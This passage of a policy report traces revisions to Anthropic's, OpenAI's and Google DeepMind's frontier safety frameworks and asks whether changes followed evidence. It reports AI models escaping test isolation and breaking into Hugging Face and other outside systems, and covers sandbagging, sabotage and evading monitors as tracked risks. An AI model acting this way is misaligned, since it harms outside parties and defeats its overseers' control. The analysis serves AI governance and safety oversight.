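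Version 2.0 tightened some other duties and loosened others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development, and it introduced internal critique and outside expert advice. But it downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching that threshold had automatically required ASL-3 safeguards. Under the new version, it only prompted more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had come to believe that the level of ability it first considered did not call for ASL-3.

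Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic wrote that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A rule that names a particular test goes out of date, so this change probably made it easier for the policy to track evidence. But it also gave outsiders less to check, because they could no longer compare a result with a figure the company had chosen before seeing it.

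### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. The standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Before Version 2.2, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covers were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. From 14 May 2025, the standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

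Anthropic justified the exclusion by the kind of harm that ASL-3 addresses. It argued that the weapons risk came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, Anthropic saw the danger as a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't depend on theft.

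This argument about probabilities is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the fact that a company can patch a jailbreak once it discovers it but can't take back stolen weights. The larger problem is that Anthropic cited no finding that had changed since March, and the only thing new about insiders in May 2025 was that the standard was about to apply.

Anthropic had made a similar change six weeks earlier, in version 2.1. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, so the ASL-4 tests were due when its first ASL-3 models arrived. It withdrew the promise on 31 March, less than two months before activating ASL-3, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels.

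Timing alone doesn't prove bad faith in either case. People often discover that a requirement makes no sense only when they have to implement it, so the weeks before a rule takes effect are a natural time to correct it. But such corrections should tighten requirements as well as loosen them, and should explain what the implementers discovered. Version 2.2 only loosened the standard, and Anthropic could have made its argument for the change a year earlier.

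### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral commitment

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved the strongest safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic hopes to follow those recommendations, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

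The row for automated research shows how the industry-wide recommendation differs from Anthropic's own plan. If AI can dramatically speed up research, the recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could misuse or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security at about level 4 on the five-level scale of RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, assess its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. The plan does not set a level of safety that Anthropic must reach before it continues.

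In the policy's introduction, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so the change was made in anticipation of the problem.

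Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement. It had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. When in doubt, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards, but its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

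Governments had meanwhile moved slowly, and the political mood in the United States had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic argued that the highest safeguards might be impossible without government help. It cited RAND's judgment that level 5 security, which should withstand the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

The biology results come closest to the kind of evidence that a review should use, because they were recent, came from testing, and bore on how thresholds work. But they don't obviously support the change that Anthropic made. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a reason to write better thresholds or to apply the safeguards early, as Anthropic had been doing, but not to make the safeguards optional. The case for making them optional rests on what competitors and governments might do.

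Critics of version 3.0 can make their case largely from Anthropic's own records, which suggest that the company dropped a commitment as it came close to binding. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, for automating AI research, Anthropic had to show which risks of misaligned goals the model posed and how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the policy, writing in the announcement that it wanted to restructure the RSP "before we reach these higher levels". The purpose of a commitment is to let other people rely on it, and they can't if the company rewrites it when it becomes hard to keep.

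*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that nobody should have relied on the policy that far. It anticipates that some readers will be upset to lose the sense that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and replies that the policy never did this. That is true of the text. But Anthropic also wrote that it had wanted the RSP to act as a "forcing function" inside the company, and a rule can do that only if people there expect it to stay in place.

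Version 3.0 still contained some firm commitments. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones. It also made two commitments that depend on its rivals. First, it will delay development if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will match them or wait. Both conditions require knowledge of other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic conceded that it will often lack this information. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, welcomed the new text's attention to insider threats, including a recommendation that safeguards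 constrain even a developer's own chief executive.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) cautiously sided with Anthropic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They valued the new reports but noted that these rely largely on self-reporting, and they worried that other companies would treat the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They thought that whether the update did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how its rivals reacted.

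GovAI's argument works only if Anthropic would probably have broken the old commitment when the time came, which is also what the critics object to. They disagree about whether it is better to admit this in advance. It probably is, since a false assurance can mislead governments as well as the public. As a test of whether commitments follow evidence, though, version 3.0 mainly supports the view that competition and politics drive change.

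### Version 3.3 and the new weapons threshold

Three months later Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses it if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing such weapons. The test is whether the model enables a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading programmes to design and deploy, from start to finish, a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Fixing the comparison at 2023 is a sensible precaution, because if each model were compared with its predecessor, a series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

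The new wording is broader in one respect and stricter in another than the threshold for advanced weapons that Anthropic had introduced in version 2.1. The old threshold concerned "moderately resourced state programs", whereas the new one covers much smaller groups. But under the old one a model only had to substantially help such a programme, and under the new one it has to be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which is a higher bar. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat of concern better. It cited no test result or expert study, so an outsider can't tell whether the change came from new evidence about biological weapons or from further thought about the wording.

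Version 3.3 also refined the rules for off-cycle updates, which work as trigger clauses. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a model that it uses only internally, it has 30 days from determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. The internal rule is valuable because a company can use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it. However, the 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination, so the company can take longer to reach that determination without missing a deadline.

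### Risk Reports and Roadmaps

The RSP's remaining deadlines are all for reporting. A Risk Report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and why the company considers the remaining risk justified. It must also review decisions made since the last report and any goals Anthropic missed. Nothing in the report obliges Anthropic to change the policy.

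Anthropic has kept to the timetable so far. It released the first report with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed on 14 August, about ten days before the six-month deadline. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

Version 3.4 allows a report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. The August report used all 30 days, with a cut-off of 15 July. With reports every six months and a one-month lag, a finding takes four months on average to appear in a report, and seven at most. That is far quicker than the European Commission's first annual review, for which the same calculation gave an average of 17.6 months and a maximum of 23.6. Even so, on the fastest of METR's three trends, the length of tasks agents can manage grows 2.6-fold in four months.

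The August report contained admissions that a company writing for show would have left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic acknowledged overlooking, in its February report, the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. It raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also said that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models, including one of the most capable, for several weeks. An outside tip alerted the company in April. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

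In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of the reports, since Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. The corrected rating is the clearest case in the RSP's history of a scheduled exercise producing an uncomfortable finding.

That finding did not change the rules. Anthropic issued no new version of the policy in the 110 days between the August report and 2 December 2026, when it last updated its web page on the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Mostly, the policy influenced the report instead. The report has a section on how the policy had changed since February, including both rewritten thresholds, so it took the new rules as its starting point.

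The first report led to some changes in version 3.4, all of them procedural. Anthropic now has to disclose when it has redacted something, as it already did in February. It no longer has to show the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. It also introduced the 30-day allowance so that it doesn't have to add very recent events to a report at short notice. As in version 2.0, Anthropic adjusted a schedule it had found hard to meet. This time the change adds at most a month of delay, which is easy to defend if it makes the reports better.

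Frontier Safety Roadmaps list goals for security, alignment (getting models to behave as intended), safeguards and policy, many with target dates, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. The goals aren't binding, but the company has committed to trying not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. By 2 April 2026 it had met two goals: launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. It had also replaced the security projects goal with more detailed ones.

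Another goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, 87 days early, after a comparison with bounties that had run from April to September. The deadline led to measurable work, although Anthropic both chose the target and judged the result. A company that sets its own goals can set easy ones, but in February Anthropic had declared only "moderate confidence" that it would meet this one.

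### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research and development more than any other. Such automation could make every other danger arrive faster. Anthropic added the threshold in version 2.0, split it in two in 2.1 and revised it in 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4.

There are two ways to cross the current threshold. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, Anthropic could observe or expect AI progress at a rate double both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen sustained without such help. This second route also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend, if it continued, would likely bring still greater acceleration.

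In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that "doubling" in this test meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of researchers, as some readers had thought. The difference is large, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily yield twice the progress. Version 3.4 addressed the case where progress from other sources slows by half and AI tools make up the loss. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without the tools, but the overall rate is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. Both decisions are defensible, and they made the threshold harder to reach.

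The second came on 8 July 2026, one week before the cut-off for the August report. In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the unredacted report, disagreed with that presentation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed", but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the assessment, read the published evidence as suggesting that the threshold had been crossed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI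 research right now* (2026).

The estimate of 1.97 was so close to the limit of 2 that the wording of the definition determined whether Anthropic had met the threshold. On 10 November, 125 days after adopting the definition, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold under that same definition, which is evidence against the suspicion that it had adjusted the wording to stay below the limit. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, crossed the threshold by itself.

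Anthropic disclosed this finding, the most important that the RSP had yet produced, in an amended prospectus rather than a Risk Report. A prospectus is the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. In an amendment eight days earlier, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The next Risk Report wasn't due until February, so the duty to warn investors of serious risks may have led Anthropic to disclose the finding sooner than it would have under the reporting schedule.

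METR's review, published five days before the announcement, may also have played a part. METR (2026) had already reviewed the same section of the February report in May, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to update the public version. Anthropic then revised the threshold in July "in light of further issues that have come up in discussion", without naming the people in the discussion. If METR was among them, this would be the only case of a Risk Report leading, through an outside review, to a substantive change in the policy.

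The consequences of crossing the threshold are unclear. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed the threshold. But its November determination concerned the pace of progress and future models, so it is debatable whether any existing model qualifies. The strongest safeguards in that row of the policy are recommendations to the industry. The dispute over version 3.0 had looked largely theoretical in February, but within nine months Anthropic had reached the threshold at which it matters.

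### Incidents, METR's access and the release pause

Anthropic had other reasons to reopen the policy that autumn. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Members of Congress summarised its account in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The search started eight days after the cut-off for the August report, so the policy did not require that report to cover it fully. The RSP does not require a revision after an incident, and Anthropic did not revise it.

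The terms for outside reviews of the company changed much more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, using only the internal report. Anthropic had the power to veto their review but made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It gave up the veto but kept a right to redact.

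METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first large product of the deeper access. AP (2026) reported its main result, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR saw far more than any reader of a Risk Report, but because of the redactions, readers of its assessment have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

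None of this is in the policy. Version 3.4 describes external reviewers who receive a report and comment on it within 30 days, a more modest arrangement than METR now has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive described embedded evaluators and other recent measures as voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The RSP did not require the pause. Version 3.1 had only made clear that Anthropic was free to take such a step, and the company is equally free to end the pause. Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Anthropic plans to publish a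 policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, a goal it added to its Roadmap in October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

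## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a dated review clause, unlike Anthropic's policy. Since April 2025, OpenAI has promised to review the framework at least once a year. The first deadline passed in April 2026, apparently without a new version or published review results. Four months later, OpenAI slowed work on its most capable model because of a threshold already in the framework.

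### Who reviews the framework, and when

OpenAI (2023) published the first version, a beta, on 18 December 2023. It described the framework as "a living document" but set no date for reviewing it. It did require its Preparedness team to send a monthly report on risks to the company's leaders, its board and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. Any team that wanted to change the framework had to submit the new wording with "a summary of evidence supporting the change (and evidence against)". The panel assessed the proposal, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

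Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed 484 days later, on 15 April 2025. It added a deadline: OpenAI promised to "review and potentially update" the framework "for continued sufficiency at least once a year". The Safety Advisory Group still considers proposed changes, and the company's leaders still decide. But version 2 dropped the monthly report and the duty to set out the evidence on both sides, which was the procedure most likely to make a review follow evidence.

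The clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the review or explain a decision to change nothing, so a private meeting would satisfy it. On 28 May 2026, six weeks after the review was due, OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on legal compliance, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI does not appear to have issued a version 3 by 5 December 2026, so version 2 has been in place for 599 days, longer than the beta was. This report therefore records the first annual review as an unexplained "no change".

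### What version 2 changed

Version 2 was unscheduled, since the beta set no date for it. OpenAI credited its own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field" in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but gave no results. Its most specific evidence was that advances in reasoning had let it add new abilities with less training, so it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. That was a real change since 2023 and justified new testing rules, but it had little bearing on which dangers OpenAI should track or what it should do about them.

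The beta tracked persuasion as one of four kinds of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model was at the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI described as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Under Version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and stopped tracking it under the framework. It also concluded that many of persuasion's dangers called for a response from society, and planned to handle the rest by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

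Mowshowitz rejected this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argued that society might cope with milder forms of persuasion but not with a model at the old Critical level, and that a company has to track a danger long before it becomes a problem. His argument seems stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI reported no finding that made persuasion look less dangerous. Persuasion did not meet a definition that OpenAI introduced in the same revision, and it is hard to see how a weapon for controlling states could fall short of "severe".

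Under the beta version of the framework, OpenAI rated each risk from low to critical. It could release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Version 2 has only two levels, High for models that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm and Critical for models that create a new route. OpenAI dropped the lower levels because it had not used them in its operations. Safeguards must now "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI previously checked safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, but it now calls that approach flawed.

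Several thresholds moved as well. In the table, a zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about.

| Critical threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects", or novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Zero-day exploits of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same novel attacks |
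| Biological and chemical weapons | Included enabling anyone to create a known threat | Help for novices with known threats counts only as High |
| AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold gain in computing efficiency | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI made the cybersecurity threshold easier to reach, which tightened the duty, and the weapons threshold harder to reach. It cited no test results for either change.

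*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an AI Lab Watch critique, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the critique concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The earlier framework's "medium" risk level wasn't very precise either, but rerunning a test could show that a model's rating was wrong.

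OpenAI loosened one commitment without mentioning it in the announcement or the change log. The beta promised that independent third parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations. Under version 2, outsiders test a model's abilities "when available and feasible", if OpenAI decides that the model warrants deeper testing.

OpenAI added a second list, called Research Categories, for dangers that could cause severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. It covers long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI must study these and review the findings periodically, but the list doesn't have thresholds that would stop a release.

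The research list brought new attention to sandbagging and undermining safeguards. OpenAI had tracked self-replication and nuclear weapons in the beta, so moving them to the list reduced the attention they received. OpenAI explained that the threat models for replication weren't mature enough, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. These are fairly good reasons, but they concern what can be measured and aren't new evidence about the danger. The list also weakens the case for dropping persuasion altogether, because risks qualify for it by failing the criteria for tracking. Mowshowitz quoted an assessment from OpenAI's own model o3 that recommended putting persuasion there.

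If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk everywhere and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

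The press report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly, and noted that critics had accused OpenAI of lowering its standards. The clause is reasonable up to a point, because guarding a model protects fewer people if attackers can already use an unguarded one of equal ability. But OpenAI judges most of the conditions itself, and "more protective than the rival" ties its minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. OpenAI cited no release that had already caused the problem. It wrote the clause in anticipation of competition, as Anthropic did with version 3.0, but kept its existing safeguards as the default.

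### Astra and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in a briefing that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so wasn't monitoring it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

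OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the incident. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

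OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

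These results fit the 2025 wording, "many hardened" systems, much better than the 2023 wording, "all software projects". Astra might still have qualified under the other criterion, devising novel attacks from a general goal, which OpenAI hadn't changed. But OpenAI's summary of its finding described flaws across many well-protected systems, so the 2025 edit may well be why Astra qualified.

OpenAI changed a good deal in practice, and the incident and the threshold each account for part of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures:

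- Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then readmitted workloads one at a time under tighter isolation.
- It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August.
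- It now monitors all such training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.
- From 7 August, because of the possible Critical rating, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

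None of this changed the framework's text. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching thresholds imagined mostly in 2023. OpenAI stressed that it wasn't simply reacting to the breach. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

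### How an old rule can respond to new evidence

A capability threshold is a conditional rule, so its text can stay the same for years while the duties it imposes change with every test. The same text covered Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had different obligations for each because their test results differed.

This is much faster than revising the text. OpenAI acted on the Astra results within days, whereas a finding waits six months on average for an annual review, even if the review adds no further delay. An unchanged document is therefore poor evidence that a company has stopped responding to what it learns. A fixed rule such as "audit once a year" would not have allowed the response to change with the results.

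A conditional rule adapts only to evidence that its drafters provided for. Version 2 required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. It did not clearly cover an internal security test that deliberately reduced the safeguards. The models escaped during such a test, and that incident, rather than a threshold, revealed the gap.

For a model rated Critical in cybersecurity, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The framework sets out such standards only for High. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level", but it reached Critical before doing so. It nevertheless restarted the large training run four days before confirming the rating, and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for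 release.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it specified the new standards in August, outside the framework, and that the halt rule does not require them to be in the text. There was also some evidence for the safeguards. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI wrote the standard and decided that Astra met it within about four weeks, with a release waiting. It would have been better to set the standard before knowing which model had to pass it.

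A working annual review could have made a difference here. In February 2026, two months before the review was due, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. That gave anyone reviewing the framework in April good reason to notice that it had no standards for the next level up.

It also became less clear who would do such a review. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which had maintained the framework under the beta. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web and said that its leads for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both accounts. In both, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks. That may work well for testing a model against a threshold, but it could leave nobody responsible for checking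 whether the thresholds as a whole still make sense.

The threshold's effect on OpenAI's decision to slow Astra is also uncertain. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny and already tightening security after the Hugging Face breach, so it might have slowed Astra without any framework. But the company could have avoided or postponed the inconvenient Critical rating, and it named the framework as its reason for acting. OpenAI also kept the framework's text until after the threshold applied, whereas Anthropic had replaced its policy in February 2026 as its research threshold came close. OpenAI's promised rewrite could still loosen the framework.

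### A limit tied to perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed limits that depend on a general measure of AI progress instead of a date or a list of dangerous abilities. The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next one. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each actual token)

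A lower log-perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers also call this pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on its test data, but does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on a limit and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Unlike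 the Critical thresholds, these limits could protect against dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

Tying reviews to measured progress instead of the calendar would also make them more frequent when progress sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the figures OpenAI published for its models since GPT-3.5 and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A rule requiring developers to stop and show better safeguards after every fall of 0.02 would have triggered checks about eleven months apart on the old trend and less than seven weeks apart on the new one.

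Perplexity also has an advantage over the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was the right basis for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, which misses gains in efficiency.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its figure per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 700, the average is 0.7 for a company that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.54 for one that divides it into 1,300. Measuring per character on a shared text would fix this problem.

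On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer raised deeper objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

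Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game, because a company could stay under the limit by changing its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

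The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is evidence against using loss as the only measure, though Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add three measures: overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These track the dangers more directly, but they require more judgment. Anthropic twice narrowed its definition of accelerated research in 2026, and METR disputed how Anthropic had presented the result. A company that wants to avoid a limit can manipulate a simple number or argue about a complicated one, so someone outside the company would need to check the measurement in either case.

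## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, at intervals of 263, 230 and 207 days. It has published updates more regularly than Anthropic or OpenAI, but not because of a review clause, since the framework had no dated clause until the third version. The revisions added some real duties, but Google DeepMind tied few of the changes to a particular finding. After one model came close to the threshold for weapons, the company defined that threshold differently in the next version.

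### From "periodically" to once a year

In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* and in version 2.0, Google DeepMind promised to review the text "periodically". Version 3.0 (2025) set the first deadline, stating that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", and sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's compliance with it. This combined a duty to revise with a trigger clause, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had gone as far.

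Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) changed "updated" to "reviewed", ending a duty to revise that had lasted 207 days. The company can now meet the deadline by examining the text without changing it, and it doesn't have to publish what it finds. A good argument for the new wording is that a duty to revise encourages cosmetic changes. But the change log omits this edit, which altered what the company must do, although the version 2.0 log recorded the correction of a wrong web link.

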